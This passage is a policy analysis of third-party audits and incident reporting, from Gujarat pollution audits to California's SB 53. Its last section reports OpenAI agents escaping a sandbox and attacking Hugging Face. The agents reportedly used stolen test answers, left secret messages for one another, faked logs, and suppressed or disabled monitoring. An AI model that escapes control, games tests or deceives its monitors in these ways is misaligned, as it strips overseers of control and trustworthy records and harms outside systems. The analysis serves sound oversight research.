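The researchers also had the colleges test a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke and that 73% were just under it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% exceeded the limit and only 19% were just under it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the legal limit.

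The new arrangement cut these false readings by about 80%, but auditors under the new rules still reported too many plants just below the particle limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, mainly because they released less into the water. The size of this effect depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, since most of the reduction came from plants far above the limits.

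Those plants faced the greatest risk of a severe penalty. When the board's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. A truthful report changed a plant's conduct where a severe penalty was likely.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business despite the repeat tests. Without the repeat tests, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers.

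Each year, about three in ten plants filed no audit, and the new system did not change that. The experiment also lasted only two years, too short to show whether the colleges would eventually start colluding with the auditors they checked. The results still persuaded the board, whose leaders approved similar rules in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the 2015 rules require random assignment.

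### Who would audit an AI developer?

When Illinois's yearly audits begin, each large developer will choose and pay its own auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the reform. An AI auditor might have more to lose from a scandal than a small pollution laboratory. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, but they add that recent American history suggests this isn't enough. There are also only six large developers, so an auditor that offends one may lose a sixth of its possible business.

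A better auditor also wouldn't solve the problem of small fines. If the fine *F* is capped at $1 million and the gain from concealment *G* is $10 million, a firm that is certain to be caught (*p* = 100%) still comes out $9 million ahead. An audit would deter concealment mainly if its findings reached customers, insurers or the public, whose reaction could cost the firm far more than the fine.

California has come close to requiring audits more than once. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) set out amendments that would have required developers to have yearly outside audits of whether they followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the legislature left it out of the final act.

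SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, takes a less direct approach. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the June 2026 text, under which a new seven-member state commission would write standards for AI audits and review them every year. Two members would come from companies that develop or use AI. The commission would also write the procedures for suspending an auditor, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading report. The bill would take effect only if AB 1405, a companion bill on registering AI auditors, also became law.

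That text would not have required any developer to have an audit, and a company would not have been liable merely for failing to meet one of the commission's standards. The commission also would not have assigned auditors, set their fees or repeated a sample of their tests. Gujarat's old system already had qualified auditors and the threat of decertification, but the threat meant little because nobody checked the readings.

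A state could adapt the Gujarat package for AI. It could keep a list of approved evaluators, assign one to each developer at random, and pay them from a levy on the industry. New York already charges large developers for the cost of running its law. A second team could repeat one in five of the evaluator's tests on the same model. Assignments would probably have to last several years, because an evaluator needs months to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues recommend longer terms in such cases. The supply of evaluators is a harder problem. If only three or four organisations can test for sabotage or biological risk, and most have already worked for the developers, random assignment offers little independence.

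### Evaluators inside the company

In a June 2026 proposal for federal law, which the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic said developers should have to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, and could question staff. It would then publish a review covering whether the company had redacted too much and where the evaluator disagreed with the company. It could generally publish whatever it liked except confidential information.

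These terms are good on access and publication but weaker on selection, because the developer would still hire the evaluator. "No financial interest" presumably rules out owning shares, but an evaluator that hopes for next year's contract also has a financial interest.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, whatever its competitors did, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Later that month, both men signed a White House accord that covers internal and external auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

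An embedded evaluator who is in the building every week could catch things that a yearly audit would miss, such as the company switching on an extra monitor only for the last nine days of a quarter. The danger is that embedded evaluators come to see problems from the company's side. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client, which is a reason to rotate evaluators.

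It is unclear how far the two companies have kept these promises. Outsiders had already done substantial work by invitation, including METR's assessments of internal models and the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, where METR and Redwood Research had limits on what they could examine. Embedding evaluators would go further, but its value depends on the contract. If the company picks the evaluators, pays them and can dismiss them, they are in the same position as Gujarat's old auditors, but with better access. A public promise makes dismissal embarrassing, which gives them some protection those auditors lacked.

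Congress may settle some of this. According to AP, the leading proposals in December 2026 included continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, but lawmakers had not agreed on what a final bill should contain. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which advocates compulsory audits, argues that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful, which would make delay more harmful.

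### Employees who speak up

Regulators and auditors uncover only a minority of the corporate frauds that come to light. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. These are shares of detected frauds, so they can't show how much fraud went undetected.

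Employees had good reason to keep quiet. In 82% of the cases with a named whistleblower, that person was dismissed, resigned under pressure or lost responsibilities. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to come forward. In health care, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can claim part of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the reward.

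Employees probably matter even more in AI than in banking. A bank's transactions with other firms leave a trail, but the dozen people who tested an internal model may be the only ones who know how it behaved in testing, so one honest engineer could raise *p* more than a yearly audit.

SB 53 protects some of these people, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a serious danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards.

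The broader July 2025 draft would have protected employees in general and stopped developers from using contracts to silence outside organisations that assess catastrophic risk. Under the final act, a software engineer who finds a dangerous result while fixing a server may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law covers reports of illegal conduct, but running a dangerous model internally may be legal. An outside evaluator has to rely on what its contract permits.

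SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no reward. The SEC pays its whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, but only when those penalties exceed $1 million. A single California fine is capped at $1 million, so it would not qualify. If California paid the same percentages without that threshold, an employee could earn at most $300,000 from one fine, while risking a career and perhaps shares worth several million dollars.

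Secrecy also makes a false summary harder to expose, because an employee has to know both what happened and what the company told the state. Hundreds of employees can compare a public release report with what they saw at work. Perhaps only a few lawyers and executives read the quarterly summary before it goes to the state, and some of them will have helped write it.

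## What happened when other technology firms had to report?

Companies that test self-driving cars in California have had to report to the state every year since 2014, which gives them a longer record of periodic reporting than other AI developers. In 2026 the state dropped the main figure in those reports because it had revealed too little about safety. A federal order has required crash reports since 2021, and one of them led to a criminal fine. Germany required social media companies to report periodically, and New York City required employers to have yearly audits. In both places, firms had a lot of control over what they counted.

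### California's disengagement reports

A *disengagement* happens when a self-driving system is switched off, usually because a test driver has taken over. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, companies had to report a disengagement only if the technology had failed or if safety required the driver to take control immediately. Once a year, each company reported where and why these disengagements had happened, who had started them, and how many miles each car had driven itself each month.

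Deciding when safety "requires" a driver to step in takes judgement. If a driver brakes because a cyclist wobbles, nobody finds out what the car would have done. One company might count that as a disengagement, while another might consider it a precaution and leave it out.

The first reports, which covered the period up to November 2015, differed widely. The counts and mileages below come from Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers*.

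| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 341 | 424,331 | 1,244 |
| Volkswagen | 260 | 14,945 | 57 |
| Delphi | 405 | 16,662 | 41 |
| Nissan | 106 | 1,485 | 14 |
| Bosch | 625 | 935 | 1.5 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 967 | 1,337 | 1.4 |
| Tesla | 0 | Not stated | Unknown |

Google's cars were probably much better than Mercedes-Benz's, but not 900 times better. Tesla's figures were even harder to interpret. It reported no disengagements one year and 182 in 550 miles the next. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* found that nearly all of the 182 involved four cars on one long weekend, possibly during the filming of a promotional video. Tesla did much of its testing in other states and on test tracks, which the reports didn't cover.

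Apple's reports show how much a company's disengagement rate depends on what it counts. Apple reported disengagements very broadly until June 2018. From July it reported only "important" ones, which might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's self driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV*. Apple's cars had one disengagement every 1.1 miles on the broad count and one every 2,005 miles on the narrow count, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019). Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, reported one every 11,017 miles in 2018. It therefore looked about 10,000 times better than Apple on the broad count, but only five or six times better on the narrow one.

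Waymo also left a disengagement out of its count if its simulation showed that nothing bad would have happened had the driver not taken over. 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* considers this probably the right approach, because companies want drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, without worrying about a government report. But it meant that Waymo used its own simulator to determine which disengagements to report to the state. If the simulator missed the same dangers as the car, the report would leave out the events that officials most needed to see.

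### Why the leaders rejected the figure

In February 2019, Waymo (2019) publicised a 50% fall in its disengagement rate. A year later it said the measure gave no relevant insight into its cars' abilities. Kyle Vogt, a founder of its rival Cruise, called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use (Claims Journal, 2020), even though Cruise's miles per disengagement had risen 134% in 2019. These two companies had the best figures in the state, so their criticism is more believable than it would be from companies that the measure made look bad.

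The ranking could also make testing more dangerous. Safe Autonomy (2020), a blog on self-driving safety, called disengagements "probably a harmful metric" because they reward the wrong behaviour. A driver who knows that every takeover counts against the company may wait too long to take the wheel. A company can also improve its rate by testing on empty roads, where its engineers will learn less.

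The reports still gave the public some useful information. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog called them a "window" into the technology, according to Automotive Testing Technology International, and used them to argue that the cars weren't ready to drive without a human on board. A report of hundreds of takeovers in a thousand miles supports that argument under almost any definition of a takeover. The figures were much less useful for comparing the leading companies. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), describes them as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Companies also didn't have to report disengagements for cars running under a deployment permit, so the public got less of this information as a company moved from testing to commercial service.

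### What California changed

On April 28, 2026, California approved new rules that replaced disengagement reporting, which "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). Companies testing autonomous vehicles no longer have to report precautionary takeovers, but they must report *system failures*, cases in which a driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

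California DMV's *Order to Adopt* makes several other changes:

- Reports on system failures, miles driven and cars that get stuck in traffic are due every month instead of every year.
- A company must report a system failure whatever its simulations predict.
- A company with no failures in a month must say so.
- The department can ask for more data, such as sensor recordings from the 30 seconds before a failure, and can suspend the permit of a company that doesn't answer.

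Companies must also report hard braking, which the rules define in physical units. An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles an hour), braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more. Two companies with the same braking data should get the same count. But fewer events don't always mean a safer car, since a car that failed to detect a pedestrian wouldn't brake.

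Companies must still use judgement when reporting system failures, because they have to decide whether a malfunction caused the takeover. Commenters had urged the state to use this measure in place of disengagements, partly to avoid reporting routine events. It covers less than the old measure, though that doesn't make it a bad one. The new monthly reports became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect, too recently to show whether they work better.

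### The federal crash order

Before 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, had few timely sources of information about crashes involving automated cars, and what it received varied between companies, according to Ballard Spahr (2023). In June 2021 it ordered 108 named companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars or driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a human supervises. Companies had to file the first report of a crash within 24 hours, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). They reported less serious crashes of self-driving cars monthly.

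The order covers a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A company therefore can't avoid a report by designing a system that hands control back to the driver a moment before impact.

Unlike disengagement reports, the crash reports that companies send to NHTSA don't have to include mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. A company with 20 crashes in 10 million miles looks worse than one with five crashes in a million, although its rate is less than half as high. NHTSA plans to collect mileage and fleet size under a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*.

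The deadline also runs from when the company learns of the crash. A carmaker whose vehicles automatically send back crash data will learn of many more crashes than a carmaker that relies on customer complaints, so the company with the best monitoring can appear to have the most dangerous cars.

In 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order. Companies now have five days to file a report (Mondaq, *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*), and several companies no longer have to report the same crash (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). This should improve the data, since NHTSA had warned that multiple reports of one crash could inflate its totals. Advisers to the incoming president had reportedly wanted to abolish the order. Consumer Reports welcomed its survival but complained that the changes did little about companies that fail to report crashes (*Transportation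 Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*).

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the taxi tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet and severely injured her, Fortune (2024) reported.

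The next day, Cruise staff briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA, the DMV and other officials. They played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. In a report quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that connection problems kept some officials from seeing that part and that Cruise's staff "did not verbally point out these facts". The firm also found that more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging.

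Cruise also had to file a written crash report under the federal order. The report it sent NHTSA on October 3 described the collision but omitted the dragging, as did an update about ten days later. Cruise's public statement also omitted the dragging. Staff were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed the taxi for the first impact, and they never updated the statement, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.

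The DMV later said it had seen the video only up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another government agency. It then obtained the full recording, and on October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Cruise maintained it had shown the department the full video. Both could be telling the truth if the picture froze. Cruise did describe the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA, as Smith (2024) points out, but the DMV had already suspended the permits by the time that report was due.

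The penalties came from four authorities:

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of driverless testing and deployment permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million, a corrective plan and at least two years of extra reporting |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

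The utilities commission, which licenses taxi services, acted because Cruise had not told it about the dragging or given it the video, according to InsideEVs. The Justice Department's case concerned the written crash report. Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if the company kept to the agreement.

That admission is hard to reconcile with the findings of Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise had commissioned to investigate, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. The firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators in the October 3 briefings, and Cruise emphasised this when it published the firm's report. The conclusion and the admission don't strictly contradict each other, because the criminal case concerned Cruise's written report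 to regulators and not the briefings. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, much as the auditors in Gujarat were working for factories that had chosen and paid them, and Smith noticed that the firm's long report included nothing about GM's internal discussions.

The fines totaled about $2.1 million, which was trivial for GM after it had put more than $10 billion into Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage, because Cruise couldn't run its service in San Francisco without them. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the scandal may have only hastened a decision GM would have made anyway.

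### Did the reports lead to the decisions?

The DMV suspended Cruise based on a tip from another agency and a video recorded by the taxi, not on anything in the company's regular reports. Cruise's disengagement figures, which measured how often a test driver took over, would have weighed against suspension. The company had once reported roughly one disengagement every 30,000 miles, about the same rate as Waymo. But these figures could not show what a driverless car would do after hitting someone.

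Crash reports mattered more to NHTSA. In mid-October it opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, citing two company reports of injuries and videos posted online by the public. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software that had made the taxi pull over. The crash order therefore helped start the investigation, but the full video was probably more important to the recall.

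The written report was most useful to prosecutors. If Cruise had left the dragging out only in conversation, they would have had to prove who said what over a bad video connection. Because the law required a written account, they had a dated document that clearly omitted the dragging. A reporting duty can therefore help the government punish a company even when the report misinforms its first readers, as long as the truth comes out some other way.

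Investigators had several ways to learn the truth in this case. The crash was on a public street, firefighters freed the victim, and the taxi's cameras recorded what happened. An AI agent that misbehaves on a developer's own servers may leave detailed logs, but the developer controls them, and there may be no injured bystander to prompt an investigation.

### Facebook's complaint form

Under Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), large social networks had to publish a report every six months on complaints about illegal content. For the second half of 2018, Twitter reported 256,462 complaints and YouTube 250,957, while Facebook, which was larger than Twitter in Germany, reported 500. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that observers attributed Facebook's low figure to its complicated complaints procedure.

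Facebook users could report a post as a breach of the company's own rules or fill in a separate NetzDG form. According to Facebook (2019), the form was in the site's help section and asked for information including full contact details. Facebook counted only complaints made on that form. If someone reported a Nazi symbol with the ordinary reporting tool, the complaint wasn't included in the total, even if Facebook deleted the post.

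Facebook's total counted the people who had found and completed its form for complaints under German law, so it was a poor measure of how much illegal content users had seen. The company had a reason to keep this form separate from its channel for reporting breaches of its own rules, since a user who reports such a breach isn't necessarily alleging a crime under German law. But few users know the difference, and Facebook had designed the process a complaint had to go through to be counted.

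In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million over its report for the first half of 2018. The main reason was that the report undercounted complaints about illegal content, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook hit with fine for under-reporting illegal content complaints in Germany* (2019). The office also faulted what Facebook had disclosed about how it handled complaints and what it told the people who made them. The maximum fine for these breaches was €5 million, according to Clifford Chance's *Facebook issued with 2 million euro fine* (2019). Facebook said at the time that it would object to the fine, according to CMS Law-Now's *Facebook fined EUR 2 m for infringement of Germany's Network Enforcement Act* (2019).

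The fine didn't quickly change the number of complaints Facebook reported. Its next report, published the same month, listed 674. The head of the office told the Bundestag that, by the end of May 2020, it had opened about 1,440 proceedings under the law and issued one fine, which was not yet final. Most of those proceedings concerned how platforms handled particular complaints rather than their reporting. The EU's Digital Services Act has since largely replaced the German law.

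Public, simultaneous reports did help outsiders spot the problem. A total of 500 complaints might have seemed like good news by itself, but it looked absurd beside the more than 250,000 each that Twitter and YouTube reported. The totals were still a poor guide to the platforms' content, because Twitter removed content in only about 9% of cases and YouTube in about 22%.

### Hiring algorithms in New York City

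New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to the users of AI instead of its developers. An employer may not use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

The audit's main figure is the *impact ratio*, which compares how often the tool selects people of each race or sex. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave a lot to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

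For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audits and notices to candidates. The students found audits at 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices at 13.

Nobody can tell from those numbers how many employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgement or plays a dominant part in the decision, for example if its score outweighs every other factor. An employer that uses software to rank 5,000 applicants can decide that its recruiters give other factors at least as much weight, and publish nothing. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" over whether the law applies to them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, where a missing audit may mean that the employer has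 no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is breaking the law.

This discretion may also have skewed which audits were published. Nearly all of the published audits showed impact ratios above 0.8, the level below which a difference in hiring rates is commonly considered suspicious. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or deciding that the law didn't cover it. NHTSA avoided some of this uncertainty by naming the 108 companies that had to obey its crash-reporting order.

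In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how the city handled complaints and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

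According to the Comptroller's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. A rejected applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her has no reason to complain, so an agency that waits for complaints will hear less about employers that hide their use of it. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The law requires employers to post their audits publicly, so students could at least find out how few there were.

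## What has the first year of frontier AI reporting shown?

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, which gives California the longest record of frontier AI reporting in the United States. Most of what the public learned that year about AI systems escaping control came from sources other than the required reports: companies that volunteered it, a company that was attacked, journalists and, in November, a lawsuit. Officials may have learned something from the quarterly summaries, but nobody outside the state government and the companies can tell.

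### The missing record of quarterly summaries

If six large developers had kept to the default schedule, they would have sent about 18 summaries by the end of September, but the true number could be anywhere from none to that many. Some developers may have switched to a yearly schedule without the public knowing. There is no public count of the summaries or list of the companies that filed, and no sign of what officials did with anything they received. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains how to file but gives no figures.

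The law probably doesn't require this much secrecy. SB 53 protects the summaries, but a list of companies that filed on time would reveal nothing about any model.

At an August 10 hearing of the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Her remark suggests that, seven months after the law took effect, even a legislator responsible for the subject had no way to check compliance, though it isn't evidence that a company broke the law. She also called it "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed, so legislators may have expected few reports at first.

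Outsiders have had more success with the documents that SB 53 makes public. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore called for safeguards against a model deceiving its developer, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. The framework's wording was loose enough to support either reading. But the group could make its allegation only because OpenAI had published the framework and the system card. No outsider could do the same with a quarterly summary.

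### Who disclosed the July breach?

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without outside help. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack. On July 21 OpenAI said its models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had disclosed a separate case a day earlier, in which another unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

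Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators at the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

OpenAI announced the breach sooner than SB 53 would have required. If the law had covered the breach, and the 15 days had started on July 21, the company could have waited until August 5 to tell the state. The required report, a date and a short statement, would probably have contained less than OpenAI's public account. But officials lacked information from the two months before the attack.

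### Did the law require a report?

Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm on a larger scale than the breach caused. Only the fourth, which concerns a model that deceives its developer, could have applied. In July, Arnold and Llerena split this category into three elements, all of which an event must meet, and examined each separately.

To meet the criterion, the agents had to have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They got around their restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which looks like deception, but they may simply have used every available means of finishing the task. In July, nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

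The deception also had to happen outside a test meant to provoke it. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better because the law excludes only a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

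Finally, the event had to demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought this was the hardest element to meet. Nobody was hurt, the financial harm was limited, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes the possible consequences of its actions more serious.

The evidence of deception became much stronger in late August, when METR published its findings. According to Mission Local's account of METR's report, the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log seems a fairly clear way to deceive its monitors. The question of catastrophic risk also looks more open than Snow suggested. Under SB 53, a billion-dollar cyberattack without meaningful human oversight counts as a catastrophe, and about 700 agents had just carried out a much smaller attack on their own. A lawyer could now reasonably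 argue that OpenAI owed the state a report.

Snow answered about two weeks before METR's report came out. A Cal OES spokesperson still defended the law's scope in a later statement to Mission Local, saying SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Arnold and Llerena had warned about this problem. A company has to know whether its agents were deceptive before it knows whether it must report, although the report is meant to reveal such facts. In this case, the public got the evidence of deception because OpenAI chose to let investigators in.

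A disclosure in early October came closer to fitting the law's wording. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI said it had found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The agents were apparently in ordinary use, not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The law would still have required a report only if the agents had actually deceived the company and this demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. It isn't public whether OpenAI filed one with Cal OES.

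### Could a quarterly summary have given earlier warning?

OpenAI later acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, two months before the attack, according to Mission Local. Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident that month, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website, but that did not become public until September. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

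California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping before they attacked Hugging Face (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says it has worked extensively since the attack to understand what its models did, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

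If OpenAI filed by calendar quarter, its summary for April to June would have covered the period of all three events. OpenAI would have had to file it within about ten days of the quarter's end for it to reach Cal OES before the attack began around July 11. A summary that took a month to prepare would have arrived on July 31, nearly three weeks after the attack began. A monthly report on May, with the same delay, would have arrived on June 30.

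The summary's required contents are a bigger obstacle than its date. It has to cover only assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A hijacked website falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI might never have assessed the May events as a catastrophic risk. SB 53 also doesn't define "internal use", and a company could argue that testing a model doesn't count as using it. OpenAI could probably have filed a truthful, legally adequate summary on July 1 that mentioned none of the warning signs.

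A better reporting law might have made OpenAI pass on the signs, but only if some of its staff understood them in May. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that it is an open question what OpenAI knew and when.

A simpler report might have worked better than a summary of assessments. The state says OpenAI has acknowledged to Bonta's office that agents slipped out of its control more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, so some may have been trivial. But if even a quarter of them happened before July, a form requiring OpenAI to report how often staff had lost control of an agent would have shown about 20. A reader could have asked about that number without much expertise, and OpenAI would not have had to decide first whether any one case raised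 the risk of catastrophe.

Closer monitoring would raise the count of cases, as with the federal crash reports on self-driving cars. OpenAI's 80 cases therefore don't show that it was less safe than a company that has disclosed two.

### Who else should have heard?

SB 53 requires developers to report to California's government, but it gives foreign governments no right to learn that a Californian company's AI agents have been in their systems. In the Australian case, the law set OpenAI no deadline for warning Australia unless someone was in danger of death or serious injury.

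The same gap exists in California. Companies there must disclose a data breach when hackers get into their systems, as KQED notes, but the state has no similar public disclosure rule for a company whose AI did the hacking. The law therefore did more to ensure that Hugging Face's users would hear about the breach from Hugging Face than from OpenAI.

Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to pass incident information to companies that may be vulnerable, and to share some of it with close allies. If agents exploit an unknown flaw in a piece of software, every other company that uses the software is exposed until somebody tells it about the flaw. They note that the EU's AI Act already lets European authorities exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU under a signed agreement. California could partly do this by requiring a developer to notify the owner of any outside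 system that its agents enter without permission.

### What the outside inquiry left out

METR and Redwood Research gave the public its best independent account of the attack, but OpenAI limited their inquiry. They could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

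These limits ruled out most of the questions about preparedness that Arnold and Llerena had listed in July. They had asked how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took, whether earlier incidents should have alerted the company, and whether the test environment was secure enough. Calvin thought the researchers had done a good job, but said their report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

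OpenAI deserves some credit, since no law required it to let investigators in and their findings were unflattering. But a company that invites an inquiry can choose which dates it covers. This one left out the weeks that would have shown whether OpenAI had missed a warning.

The state could ask those questions itself once it opened an investigation. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued on November 16. From what is public, California got far more information about OpenAI's internal incidents through its lawyers than through its reporting system. Even so, the state says in its complaint that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

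The suit relies on older and more general laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance. The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, a fifth of the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. A court might count violations differently. The suit also seeks an order to change OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those remedies could cost the company much more than the penalties.

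### Did SB 53 fail, or was it never meant for this?

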